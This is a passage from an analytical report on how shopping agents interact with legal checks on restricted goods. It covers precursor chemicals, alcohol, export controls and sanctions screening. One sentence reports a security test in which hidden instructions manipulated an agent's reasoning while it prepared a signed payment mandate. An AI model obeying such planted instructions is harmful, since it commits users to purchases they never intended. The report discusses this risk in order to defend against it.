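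*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) concludes that this chain of signatures settles whether the user authorised the purchase. The user may still not have been entitled to make it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a mandate can contain, including sellers, items, quantities, amounts, dates and how often the agent may repeat a purchase. None concerns age, a licence or intended use. The protocol does require the seller to verify that the agent is "approved to purchase these particular items", but this refers to the user's approval, not to legal entitlement.

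Developers can add new conditions to AP2, so somebody could define one for "holds a precursor licence". But the user's signature on it would prove only that the user made the statement, and only the licensing authority can vouch that it is true. In one variant of AP2, the signature is made with the agent provider's key, so it does not even come from the person claiming to hold the licence.

Even as proof of permission, a mandate is reliable only if the agent prepared it correctly before it was signed. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2026) discusses a security test of AP2 in which hidden instructions manipulated the agent's reasoning while it was preparing the mandate. The cryptography still worked, so it protected the wrong purchase.

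Mandates can also remove a safeguard. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a user has to complete the checkout by hand on a trusted screen unless the systems support AP2 mandates. If the systems do, and the user has approved the purchase in advance, there may be no human to read a question about licences.

### How an agent could carry proof of entitlement

The Universal Commerce Protocol's standard buyer record contains a name, an email address and a telephone number. An agent can add "eligibility" claims, such as student status, which the protocol treats as unverified. In its worked example, the seller provisionally applies a student discount and returns a link where the buyer can prove their status. Once the buyer does so, the seller receives the result directly and the checkout can proceed. If the proof fails, the agent can try again or withdraw the claim.

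The same sequence could work for a precursor licence, and it protects privacy because the agent needs to know only whether the check succeeded. But it was designed for benefits such as student discounts. Sellers must ignore claims they don't recognise and let the checkout continue, so a claim to be a professional user gives no protection if the seller hasn't marked the bleach as restricted. When an agent withdraws a claim, the seller recalculates the order without it, so a student would pay full price. If the claim concerned a licence, the seller would have to remove the product from the basket. UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) does require sellers to enforce eligibility at checkout using binding transaction data, such as the delivery address, rather than provisional hints the agent may have sent earlier.

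The proof could come from a linked account. The protocol lets a user connect an agent to their existing account with a seller, and a chemical supplier could attach its Article 8 check to that account. This fits the one-year exemption well, since the supplier has the date of the check and the order history. But an account only identifies the customer, whose entitlement can vary with the purchase. For example, Brannon (2026) writes in *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales* that a company buying wine for an office party belongs in the consumer checkout, while a restaurant buying bottles for resale belongs in the trade checkout. He advises sellers to check the type and expiry date of a trade customer's licence, and to limit the account to authorised buyers and approved delivery addresses.

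Another option is an identity wallet, a phone app that holds digital credentials signed by the bodies that issued them. In one common format, SD-JWT, the issuer signs a list of hashes, each made from one fact about the holder (such as "over 18") and a random number. The holder reveals a single fact and its random number, and the seller's software recomputes the hash and checks that it is in the signed list. The seller doesn't see the holder's name or date of birth. AP2 uses the same format for mandates, so sending a credential with a mandate shouldn't be technically difficult. Persuading licensing authorities to issue credentials in this form will probably take longer.

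EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens and residents a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. Member states must also let credential issuers check facts such as age, professional qualifications, public permits and the power to represent a company against official records. These facts cover most of what Article 8 requires, but not intended use. The wallet law also doesn't require anyone to issue national precursor licences as digital credentials. Banks and very large online platforms will have to accept wallets, but a small chemical supplier probably won't have to. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses, which would suit trade customers better.

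In a February 2026 concept paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on identifying AI agents, authorising them and tracing their actions to a responsible human. This would help a seller reject impostors, as would certification of agents by card networks, but identifying an agent does not establish that the person it is buying for has a licence.

The remaining option is for the agent to hand the purchase over to the user at the seller's checkout. The Universal Commerce Protocol's draft lists regulatory and entitlement rules among the reasons to do this. Sellers' systems already force such hand-overs. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer describes submitting a checkout with every field filled in and getting an error that required the buyer to finish on the merchant's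 site.

| Method | Privacy | Forgery and misuse | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked account | The seller keeps a full file on the customer | Hard to fake after a proper check, but whoever controls the account can order | Available where the seller supports it, one seller at a time |
| Wallet credential | The buyer can reveal a single fact | Very hard to forge, though someone may use another person's phone | Starting in the EU, with few relevant licences |
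| Hand-over | The agent need not see the documents | Depends entirely on the seller's own check | Available almost everywhere |

For now, an agent should use hand-over by default and a linked account for suppliers its user buys from regularly. Wallets look most useful for age checks, where the seller needs only one fact. They offer less privacy under Article 8, because the seller has to identify the customer and keep the information for inspectors.

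### Alcohol: a check at the order and another at the door

Alcohol sellers often check age twice. A website may ask for a date of birth or an identity document when the customer orders, and the courier then checks the age of whoever accepts the parcel. According to Brannon, Louisiana requires both age verification and a signature at delivery, and the UK expects online retailers to verify the recipient's age at the door. Texas requires shops covered by its rule to inspect and electronically scan identity documents, and disciplinary action against businesses starts in September 2027. Brannon's article is an opinion piece and his company sells services to online shops, so a seller should confirm these rules before relying on them.

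The delivery check is valuable because a person has to answer the door, and an agent can't affect that by ticking a box on a website. But the person who answers may not be the one who ordered the wine. A refusal at the door also comes after the seller has paid for shipping, and the seller then has to pay for the return.

Brannon argues that alcohol sellers now need one record showing that the human is legally allowed to buy and another showing that the agent followed that human's instructions. This seems right for other regulated goods too. The big services have mostly avoided the issue so far. OpenAI and Google both exclude alcohol. Google does this by not offering direct checkout in its AI Mode search for products that need an identity check.

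A courier can check an age from a document, and could also confirm that a parcel of wood bleach has reached the right company. But the courier can't verify what the company will do with it, so the seller has to rely on what the customer says about the intended use.

### Who answers the question about intended use

If a seller asks what a chemical is for, the agent should pass the question to the user and send back the user's answer. It should never write the answer itself, even when it could do so accurately.

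The main reason is that the seller uses the answer to distinguish between buyers. EU law treats a customer's failure to explain the use plausibly as a warning sign. A language model can nearly always produce a plausible explanation, because it can match uses to trades. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of honest buyers and 40% of dishonest ones give a convincing answer. An unconvincing answer is then 12 times as likely from a dishonest buyer as from an honest one (60% divided by 5%). If agents wrote the answers, they could raise both figures to 99% without intending to deceive anyone. An unconvincing answer would then be equally likely from either group, and the question would no longer help the seller tell them apart.

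The agent may also be wrong about the intended use. It might know from past orders that the workshop bleaches oak, but not that the owner wants this bottle for the boat. The customer's statement is also a declaration for which somebody takes responsibility, and that doesn't really happen if the agent writes it and the owner never reads it.

A dishonest user can still lie, or have a different chatbot draft the lie. But the rule means the user has to make the false statement deliberately, and it keeps the agent from supplying a cover story to someone who hadn't thought of one.

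A more practical objection is that the agent often already knows the answer because the user has mentioned it. If the user wrote "I need to lift a water stain out of an oak table", the agent can show them that sentence next to the seller's question and ask whether to send it, so the answer is still the user's. The agent shouldn't improve the wording, suggest uses that sellers tend to accept, or try a second answer after the first has led to a refusal. If the seller offers a list of options, the user should see the whole list with nothing preselected. The agent may translate the answer as long as the seller also receives the original.

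The agent can still do most of the paperwork. It can fill in the company's name, address and VAT number from the user's records, and copy the CAS number and concentration from the safety data sheet. The seller can check all of these independently.

The Universal Commerce Protocol has an optional "intent" field that describes what the buyer is looking for, such as a gift under 50 dollars. Agents may fill it in to get better search results. Sellers shouldn't treat it as a declaration of use, and agents shouldn't use it to make one.

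### Routine reorders

Businesses will object to this rule most strongly when they reorder the same product every month, because they use agents to avoid such interruptions. But under Article 8 the seller needn't repeat the question for a year if the orders stay much the same, so a firm that makes 12 monthly purchases from one supplier will typically have to answer only once.

Switching suppliers increases the number of checks, because a new supplier has no earlier check or order history for the firm to rely on. An agent that switched to a cheaper new seller every month could trigger 12 checks a year. For restricted precursors, the agent should usually prefer a supplier that has already verified the firm, even at a slightly higher price, and tell the user why.

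Some sellers will still ask every time. The firm could prepare a standing declaration, in which an authorised employee states the product, concentration, maximum quantity, use and expiry date. The agent could attach it unchanged, with its original date, and leave the seller to decide whether to accept it. This follows the rule because a human wrote the statement and the agent only delivers it. The agent must go back to the employee if the order falls outside the declaration, or if the agent has seen something that contradicts it, such as a message saying the firm has stopped bleaching furniture.

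### The workshop's bleach

The workshop is buying from this seller for the first time, on an ordinary website. The seller asks for the company's details, proof of identity and the intended use on a form. The agent enters the name, address, VAT number and trade, then tells the owner that the seller wants to know what the litre of 30% hydrogen peroxide is for. The owner writes "lightening oak table tops for customers" and uploads an identity document directly to the seller's site. The seller checks that the use fits the trade and accepts the order.

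If the owner had written that some of the bottles were for sale to customers, the workshop would have been acting as a supplier of the precursor for those bottles and would have had its own duties to check buyers. If the bleach had been for the boat, the rules for members of the public would have applied.

Another site might only have a box marked "I am buying for professional use". The agent should leave that box to the owner as well. Even if the owner ticks it truthfully, the seller hasn't asked for the information that Article 8 requires for a first sale.

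## Checking the seller and the payment

A shop that sells 30% hydrogen peroxide to anyone who ticks a box is probably breaking the law, and the workshop's agent should check for this before it pays. The marketplace that lists a seller's goods and the company that handles its card payments have often already vetted the seller. An agent provider might hope to rely on their checks, so it needs to know what they cover.

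### How marketplaces verify traders

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, marketplaces where consumers buy from traders must identify each trader before it can list anything. They must collect the trader's name, address, telephone number, email address and payment account details, a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, and a trade register number if the trader has one. The trader must also certify that it will offer only products that comply with EU law. The marketplace must then make "best efforts" to check whether the information is reliable, for example by searching free official databases or asking for supporting documents. If the trader doesn't correct an error, the marketplace must suspend the trader. Buyers must be able to see the trader's contact details, register number and self-certification, so an agent can read them too.

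In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has applied since June 2023. It covers only high-volume sellers, those with at least 200 sales of new consumer products, worth $5,000 or more in total, on one marketplace within 12 months. The marketplace must collect the seller's bank account, tax number and contact details within ten days, and verify them within another ten. Once a seller takes in $20,000 a year on the marketplace, the marketplace must show buyers the seller's name and address. Congress wanted to make sellers of stolen and counterfeit goods easier to trace, and the law does little else.

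Both procedures establish who the trader is, but they rely mostly on the trader's own word that its products are lawful. The EU law also requires marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check random listings against official databases of illegal products. However, strong hydrogen peroxide would not appear in those databases, because it is legal to sell to eligible customers.

The EU rules exempt marketplaces that are small businesses. Both laws concern consumer sales, so a marketplace where businesses buy industrial chemicals from each other may fall outside both.

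### How a payment company accepts a shop

A shop that wants to take cards needs an acquirer, a bank or processor that accepts card payments on its behalf. The details vary, but acceptance usually goes roughly like this:

1. The shop gives its legal name, registration number, owners, bank account and a description of what it sells.
2. The acquirer verifies the business and its owners, as anti-money-laundering law requires, and compares their names with sanctions lists.
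3. It looks the shop up in a shared database of merchants whose accounts other acquirers have closed.
4. It reviews the shop's website, including the goods on sale and the delivery and refund terms.
5. It assigns a four-digit merchant category code, such as 5251 for hardware stores or 5912 for pharmacies.
6. It monitors the account afterwards for disputed payments, complaints and changes to the website.

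The card networks limit which shops an acquirer may accept. Their rules prohibit sales that are illegal where the buyer or the seller is. In 2023, for example, Mastercard told US banks to stop allowing cannabis purchases on its debit cards, because federal law prohibited the sale even in states that permitted it. For lawful but risky trades, including online gambling, tobacco and pharmacies, the networks require registration, extra checks or certification.

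Seller checks are strongest for online pharmacies. An acquirer typically wants a certificate from a specialist such as LegitScript, a private company whose certification the big card networks recognise. The certifier examines whether the pharmacy is licensed everywhere it sends medicines, who owns it, and whether it requires valid prescriptions. In the EU, an online pharmacy must also register with its national authority and display a common logo that links to its entry in the official list. A shopping agent can follow that link, but it should check that the link leads to the authority's own website, because anyone can copy a logo.

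The certificate shows only that the pharmacy is allowed to dispense and has a procedure for checking prescriptions. The pharmacy still has to check whether this customer has a prescription for this medicine.

### Why a hardware shop passes every check

Merchant screening works fairly well for pharmacies because almost everything unusual about the sale comes from the seller's line of business. A general hardware shop, by contrast, might stock 20,000 products, a few of which, such as strong wood bleach, contain a restricted precursor. It is a real company with a real address and an unremarkable merchant category, and no card network requires a certificate for selling paint and hinges. It could sell the bleach to any hobbyist and still pass every check above.

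| Check | What it covers about the seller | What it covers about the item | What it covers about the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU marketplace check | Identity and registration | Random searches for illegal products | Nothing |
| US marketplace check | Identity, bank account, tax number | Nothing | Nothing |
| Card acceptance | Identity, owners, type of trade | The general range of goods | Nothing |
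| Pharmacy certification | Licences and ownership | The kinds of medicine sold | Whether the pharmacy asks for prescriptions |

Category codes have the same weakness when a user or agent provider relies on them to limit spending. Blocking code 5251 would stop the workshop from buying sandpaper and hinges, while allowing the code would let it buy the bleach.

The networks could in theory certify hardware shops as well, but thousands of shops would have to pay for paperwork because of a handful of products. Flagging restricted products in the product data would be cheaper.

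### Advertisements from sanctioned suppliers

Some marketplaces fail to exclude even sellers that a government has publicly named. In *The Storefront Loophole*, Latham (2026) examined this problem for C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks. Latham started with the US Treasury's sanctions list, which on 20 October 2026 included 54 Chinese companies and individuals sanctioned over the illegal drug trade. Latham mapped the links among the sanctioned parties and related criminal cases, then investigated what the companies were doing at the time of the study.

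Nine companies in the network still had advertisements on three business-to-business marketplaces, all registered in the United States. The Treasury had sanctioned five of the nine in 2023. US prosecutors had indicted two others, and the Drug Enforcement Administration had seized the web domains of the remaining two.

US companies may not deal with the five sanctioned suppliers, and Latham argues that even hosting their advertisements may violate sanctions law. No comparable prohibition covers the other four, so a platform has no clear duty to remove them. An indictment is only an accusation, so an agent should treat it as a serious warning sign.

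The study found nine such companies on three platforms, but it can't show how common these sellers are because it started with known offenders and searched for them. Still, they were among the easiest sellers for a marketplace to screen out, since five had been on a public list for around three years. If a marketplace missed them, an agent can't assume that it did anything harder, such as checking whether a supplier verifies its customers. A listing therefore gives an agent no evidence that the seller is lawful.

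The same caution applies to the names of well-known payment and delivery companies in an advertisement. Latham found such names in the material and takes them as a sign that the sellers may be using those services. The names aren't evidence that the companies have approved the sellers or know about them.

### The proposed drug-precursor regulation

EU legislators are considering a much stronger duty for marketplaces, at least for drug precursors. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), file number 2025/0384, would replace two existing regulations, one for trade within the EU and one for trade across its borders. It sorts the listed substances into three categories:

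| Category | Kind of substance | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential to making drugs, but with important lawful uses | Sellers and users need a licence above set quantities |
| 2 | Traded in large amounts for ordinary industry | Controls apply only to imports, exports and related brokering |
| 3 | "Designer precursors" | Banned, with exceptions |

A designer precursor is a close chemical relative of a listed substance and has no known lawful use except research and innovation. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, a summary of the proposal, describes a rapid increase in these substances since the current rules took effect. The EU has been listing drug precursors one by one, and controls on the nine it added in 2026 apply from 18 September, according to EUDA, the EU's drugs agency. The proposal would let the European Commission ban whole groups of related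 chemicals at once.

Laboratories could still obtain small quantities for research if they notified the national authority five days before the first transaction. Larger quantities, or any other lawful use, would require a licence.

Group bans would make software checks harder. Companies told the European Commission that they wanted banned substances identified unambiguously, ideally by CAS number, but a group defined by its chemical structure can include substances that don't have a CAS number yet. The proposal would partly address this with a public information repository, including a tool to help determine whether a substance falls within a group. An agent provider would probably have to use that tool as well as its own list.

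The original proposal would require marketplaces to report suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts once they became aware of them, but would not impose a general duty to monitor. Two committees of the European Parliament want to go much further. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported on 4 November that the committees had approved their version by 85 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before its listings went live, require corrections, suspend sellers or remove listings that broke the rules, and report unauthorised sellers, or face penalties.

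This seems workable because there is an official record to check. The EU had only about 4,000 active licences and registrations for trading in drug precursors in 2023, and the proposal includes a central electronic system for managing them. A marketplace with access to that system could check a seller's number in seconds. The explosives law licenses certain buyers but not sellers, so a shop that sells wood bleach has no authorisation for a marketplace to verify. Copying the committees' rule into that law would achieve little unless legislators also created a register of sellers.

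The draft also covers more marketplaces than the Digital Services Act does, because it includes those where businesses are the buyers. But it applies to sites where buyers can conclude a contract with the seller, so it may not cover sites that only carry advertisements and leave buyers to contact the supplier themselves. Latham describes some business marketplaces that customers can use this way.

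The proposal also defines an intermediary as anyone who arranges a purchase of listed precursors for import or export on behalf of one of the parties, without taking possession of the goods. This could arguably cover an agent provider whose agent orders such a chemical from abroad, although legislators presumably had human brokers in mind. If it does, the provider may need a licence.

The proposal would also abolish the declarations that customers must now give when they buy the most sensitive drug precursors. The European Commission thinks they create paperwork without clearly helping anyone identify suspicious transactions. That is a reason not to rely heavily on a customer's statement of intended use, including the one the workshop's owner gave for the bleach. However, buyers of those drug precursors would still have to show a licence. A business buying strong peroxide has no licence to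 show, so without the statement the seller would know little more than the customer's trade.

None of this is law yet. After the committee vote, the plenary session of 11 and 12 November was the last chance to object to opening talks with EU governments, which also had to agree their own position first. BILL's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, an AI-written legislative tracker, listed the file as under negotiation on 13 November, so talks have probably begun or are close. The rules would generally apply three years after entering into force, so 2030 at the earliest. Negotiators may still drop the committees' proposed duty on marketplaces.

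### What a certified agent tells the seller

The card networks have begun to vet agents as well as merchants. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for online shops, Mastercard, Visa and American Express each run a programme to certify agents. To pass, an agent must confirm the user's identity, get permission to buy, protect payment details, follow privacy rules, and accurately record and pass on what the user asked for. An agent that passes is listed in a registry that sellers can check.

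The agent then has to prove to each shop that it is the one in the registry. It holds a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key in a directory. Each request it sends to the shop carries a signature made with the private key, the signature's start and expiry times, and a single-use random number. The shop, or the company that filters its web traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If someone copies the request and sends it again, the repeated random number or expired signature reveals the copy.

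Sellers may find this difficult to apply. Mastercard advises them to block any request whose signature is valid for more than eight minutes. But both sample requests in its guide, including one from ChatGPT's agent mode, have signatures that last an hour, so a shop that followed the advice literally would block both agents.

To make a payment, the agent provider asks the card network for a token, a substitute card number that may be limited to one use, one shop or a set period. The agent enters it in the ordinary card field, where it looks like any other card number, and the network later exchanges it for the real card. The token also lets the network and the card issuer recognise that an agent made the payment. For that reason, agents are not allowed to pay with a card the customer has saved at the shop, even when logged in to the customer's account. The workshop's agent could use a linked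 account with a chemical supplier, but would still have to pay with a token.

A seller can use the signature and the token to confirm that a known agent sent the request, that nobody altered the signed parts on the way, and that the payment came through an approved channel. The seller can't use them to check whether the user is at least 18, runs a furniture workshop or holds a licence. Verifiable Intent, a record format that Mastercard and Google released in March 2026, adds the user's verified identity and instructions to the evidence. A seller could use the identity to start a legal check, but the instructions, like a mandate, prove only that the user gave the agent permission.

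Mastercard recommends that shops remove obstacles as their trust in an agent rises, and give agents with valid signatures full access. It is sensible to remove puzzles that keep out bots, but shops should keep their age gates and questions about intended use, which serve a different purpose. Card networks could help by certifying only agents that pass legal declarations to the user and never complete them on their own. They already test how agents handle users' instructions, so adding this requirement shouldn't be expensive.

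### Checks the agent can make itself

An agent can learn a fair amount about a seller in a minute or two, mostly from public sources.

| Check | How the agent can do it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The business exists | Look up its number in the company register, or its VAT number in the EU's online validation service | A false or careless identity |
| The payee matches | Compare the name on the listing with the name at checkout | An undisclosed seller |
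| The seller has any licence its trade requires | Search the authority's own register | No right to sell these goods |
| No authority has acted against it | Search sanctions lists and announcements of indictments and domain seizures | A prohibited or high-risk seller |
| It asks what the law requires | Read the checkout before paying | Sales without the legal check |

Latham recommends the fourth check to marketplaces and the companies that serve them, but an agent provider can run it too. A provider can do most of the first four checks once for each seller and store the dated results, which is quicker than repeating them for every order.

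The last check is probably the most informative for precursors. Suppose that 1,000 shops sell strong wood bleach, 100 of them unlawfully. If 99% of the lawful shops and 90% of the unlawful ones pass a company-register check, 891 lawful and 90 unlawful shops remain, so the unlawful share falls only from 10% to about 9%. Suppose also that 95% of the lawful shops and 10% of the unlawful ones ask for the intended use at checkout. Choosing only from shops that ask leaves 855 lawful and 10 unlawful ones, so the unlawful share falls to about 1%.

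Some lawful shops don't verify professional buyers at checkout because they email new business customers before accepting the order. The agent should write to the shop before paying and ask how it verifies these buyers, since completing the order without the required check would be unlawful even though the workshop is entitled to buy the bleach.

The site with only a tick-box might pass the first four checks, with a valid VAT number, a matching payee and no entry on any sanctions list. It would fail the fifth, so the agent should look for another supplier unless the shop replies that it will carry out the full check.

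## Export controls and sanctions on orders that cross a border

The Ohio shop that sells the workshop's thermal camera could be properly registered and honestly run and still break the law by sending the camera to the wrong place. Two sets of rules apply once a parcel crosses a border. Export controls restrict goods according to their destination and intended use. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies and territories, and can cover even harmless goods such as paintbrushes.

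### The four questions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They focus on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but also cover most other commercial goods. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists the facts that determine an exporter's duties, and four of them matter for nearly every order.

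| Question | How the exporter answers it |
|---|---|
| What is it? | Find the product's entry on the Commerce Control List |
| Where is it going? | Look up the country of final destination |
| Who will receive it? | Compare the recipient with lists of restricted parties |
| What will they do with it? | Ask the customer, and look for anything that doesn't fit |

(BIS adds a fifth question, about whether the recipient also supports weapons programmes in other ways, such as by financing them.)

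Each entry on the control list has a classification number and one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The exporter looks up those reasons in the destination country's row of the Country Chart. An X in the relevant cell means the export needs a licence unless an exception applies. Software can do this lookup easily. Classifying the product is harder because it depends on technical details that a product page may leave out. An exporter can classify the product itself or ask BIS, but it remains responsible for the result, and a wrong classification doesn't excuse a missing licence.

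A product that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. The workshop's sandpaper would probably be EAR99 if it came from Ohio. Most such exports need no licence, but the prohibitions on embargoed countries, restricted recipients and weapons uses still apply. An agent that treats "EAR99" as "unrestricted" fails to check the destination, recipient and end use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) relies on the same facts but requires an authorisation to export any item listed in its Annex I, whatever the destination. General authorisations cover many lower-risk exports without an individual application. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, one covers destinations including Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Annex I changes regularly, and recent amendments include the European Commission's *Commission Delegated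 Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

An unlisted item also needs an authorisation when the authorities have told the exporter that it may be meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use in illegally exported military goods. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorisation. Member states may also require one when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. An agent can't tell whether an unlisted item needs an authorisation by searching a list, because the answer depends on what the exporter has learned.

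Under the EU regulation, making controlled software available electronically to someone outside the EU is an export, so an agent that buys a download can trigger an export check even though the order has no delivery address.

### Who the exporter is

In an ordinary online sale from the United States, the seller is the exporter and must obtain any required licence. It can hire a freight company to do the work, but BIS's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* states that acting through an agent doesn't by itself relieve anyone of responsibility. BIS wrote the rule with human agents and firms in mind, but a seller would struggle to argue that it doesn't also cover software agents.

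The main exception is a "routed" export, in which the foreign buyer agrees in writing to take over the licensing. The buyer's US representative then becomes the exporter and needs a power of attorney or other written authorisation from the buyer.

A shop's terms might include a single line such as "buyer assumes responsibility for export licensing". A shopping agent shouldn't accept that line for the user. A user who authorizes it to spend 600 euros on a camera hasn't authorized it to take on licensing duties under American law, and a furniture workshop is unlikely to have a representative in the United States who could carry them out.

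Under the EU regulation, the exporter is normally whoever holds the contract with the foreign recipient and has the power to send the goods out of the EU. When a French shop sells to a customer in Japan, the shop is the exporter.

An agent provider operating from inside the EU might itself be a broker under the regulation, which defines brokering to include arranging purchases of dual-use items between two countries outside the EU. The definition excludes transport, finance, insurance and general advertising, but selecting and ordering the goods doesn't fit neatly into any of those. The provider would have no brokering duties for most purchases, because they arise only when the authorities have warned the broker about a weapons or military use, or the broker knows of one.

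### What the buyer has to declare

An application for an individual EU export licence must include complete information about the end user, destination and end use, and normally an end-use statement. The amount of paperwork varies with the goods.

The British Export Control Organisation's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals* is one of the more demanding forms. It applies to exports to countries outside the convention. The end user has to give the name and quantity of each chemical, its CAS number where possible, the place and purpose of use, and how long the supply should last. Knowing how long it should last lets an official compare the quantity with the purpose. The end user also certifies that it won't use the chemicals for weapons or pass them on. An authorised official of the end user signs the form on headed paper, and the government of the receiving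 country signs and stamps it.

The form doesn't accept digital signatures, so even a sound cryptographic mandate would be useless here. An agent could do little more than fill in the CAS numbers for the official to check.

### Red flags when the customer is software

Most cross-border orders involve no certificate, so the seller depends on what it notices. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS gives exporters a procedure:

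1. Look for "red flags", meaning circumstances that suggest an improper end use, end user or destination.
2. If there are none, rely on what the customer has said. If there are some, ask questions.
3. Don't "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach the firm.
4. Make sure that employees pass on what they learn to responsible senior staff, because the law can treat an employee's knowledge as the firm's.
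5. Reassess everything once the answers are in.
6. If concerns remain, drop the sale, or send BIS the information and wait.

Step 2 is less strict than the EU's check on business buyers of strong peroxide. An American exporter may accept a customer's statements if nothing about the customer raises suspicion, so a false statement that an agent wrote could reach the export documents unchecked. This is another reason for the agent to pass on only the user's own answer.

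The guidance lists 29 red flags, though BIS has suspended the last one. Many of the later ones concern advanced computer chips. The first twelve are more general, and several depend on a customer talking to a salesperson.

| Red flag | What happens when an agent places the order |
|---|---|
| Reluctance to say what the product is for | Lost if the agent writes the answer, kept if the user does |
| Unfamiliarity with the product's performance | Mostly lost, since the agent has read the specifications |
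| Refusal of routine installation or training | Unreliable, since an agent told to save money may decline every extra |
| Cash offered for a very expensive item | Mostly irrelevant, since the agent pays electronically |
| A product that doesn't fit the buyer's business | Still visible if the seller knows the buyer's trade |
| A freight company as the final destination | Still visible in the address |
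| An abnormal shipping route | Still visible in the delivery instructions |

When an agent places an order, the seller can still see warning signs in the order itself but misses most of those that would appear in conversation. Some of the missing signs could also cause false alarms. A small firm may well use an agent because it knows little about thermal cameras, so a seller who phones the owner and hears a vague answer about frame rates shouldn't read much into it. The buyer's trade, the address and the quantity deserve more weight than before, as does any answer that demonstrably comes from the user.

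BIS's warning against self-blinding is awkward for sellers who want a quick checkout for agents. Its example is a firm that tells sales staff to stop customers from discussing end use. A shop that has never asked about end use probably isn't self-blinding if its orders raise no red flags, but one that asks human customers and drops the question for agents is much closer to the example. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding unfavorable information as an aggravating factor.

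The agent provider may know more than the seller does. For example, a user might mention in the chat that the camera they are buying is for a cousin in an embargoed country. US law prohibits proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation is about to occur. The law firm Davis Polk, writing about BIS's guidance for banks, explains that "knowledge" can include wilful blindness and awareness that a violation is highly probable. It is unclear whether a sentence in an AI agent's memory counts as the provider's knowledge, so a provider would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

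### Screening names and places

Sellers also have to avoid sanctioned customers. The main American list is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains. Civil liability under US sanctions is strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned person. Good faith and a decent screening system reduce the penalty but don't make the sale lawful.

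Screening software must match names that have several spellings, especially names transliterated from another alphabet. A common method counts the letters that must change to turn one name into another. "Krimea" and "Crimea" differ by one letter in six, but so do "Martin" and "Marvin", so a program that accepts the first pair as a match will accept the second. Comparing spellings also cannot connect a city such as Yalta with Crimea, so the software needs a list of places for that.

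Amazon's system failed on these points. OFAC (2020) announced on 8 July that the company would pay $134,523 to settle apparent violations between 2011 and 2018. The software had not flagged an address in "Yalta, Krimea", or orders going to Iranian embassies in other countries. An embassy in Brussels has a Belgian address, so an order sent there would pass a check of the country field alone. In several hundred cases, the software missed even correctly spelled names and addresses on the SDN list. Amazon also failed to report 362 Crimean transactions on time, so it lost the permission that would have covered them.

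The orders were mostly for cheap consumer goods and totaled about $269,000. Amazon settled for half that amount because it had reported the violations itself and OFAC judged them "non-egregious". The legal maximum penalty was over $1 billion. Amazon also agreed to improve its screening, partly by using custom lists and better blocking of internet addresses from sanctioned places.

The United States ended its Syria sanctions programme in 2025, but BIS's export rules still treated Syria as a special case in January 2026. In 2024, Congress doubled the time limit for penalising sanctions violations, including those caused by screening errors, to ten years. BIS also recommends that financial institutions look beyond official lists and compare customers with lists, drawn from trade data, of firms that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia since 2023.

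### How loosely to match

Suppose a seller handles 200,000 cross-border orders a year, and 20 of them involve a sanctioned customer. A loose name match flags 2% of orders, or 4,000, including 19 of the 20. A strict match flags 0.5%, or 1,000, including 14 of the 20. If each review takes ten minutes, the loose match takes 500 more hours and finds five more of the 20 orders, or one for every 100 extra hours. These figures are invented, and a real seller wouldn't know how many orders involved sanctioned customers.

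If every missed order led only to a penalty of half its value, as in the Amazon case, the strict setting would be cheaper. But Amazon got that formula by reporting itself and persuading OFAC that its failures were not egregious. A seller that knowingly chose to miss more sanctioned customers to save on reviews might face a larger penalty.

The agent can do better than either setting by starting with the loose match and then comparing other details, such as the address and date of birth. For example, this second comparison might clear 80% of the 3,981 false matches and wrongly clear one true match.

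| Setting | Reviews a year | Sanctioned customers caught, out of 20 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4,000 | 19 | 667 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 14 | 167 |
| Loose, then other details | 814 | 18 | 136 |

The combined approach catches more than the strict match and needs fewer reviews. Its weakness is that sellers often don't have the customer's date of birth. They could ask for it only after a name match, which is better for privacy than collecting it from everyone.

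Under any of these settings, innocent people whose names resemble common names on the list will wait for a review most often. Their agents can help by sending the name exactly as it appears on the user's identity document, and in its original script if there is one. An agent that tries to correct the spelling of a name or address may hide a true match or create a false one.

### Companies that belong to listed companies

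A company can be restricted without appearing on any list. OFAC's sanctions also cover companies owned 50% or more by sanctioned parties. BIS has its own lists, chiefly the Entity List of foreign organisations to which it restricts exports. Its restrictions have not traditionally extended to companies that listed parties own, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains.

In September 2025 BIS adopted an Affiliates Rule that would change this. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), it covers any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. If one listed company owned 30% of a camera distributor and another owned 25%, the distributor would be restricted because the stakes total 55%. The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company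 that owns 60% of a shop, the rule covers the shop, even though the listed company's indirect share is only 36%.

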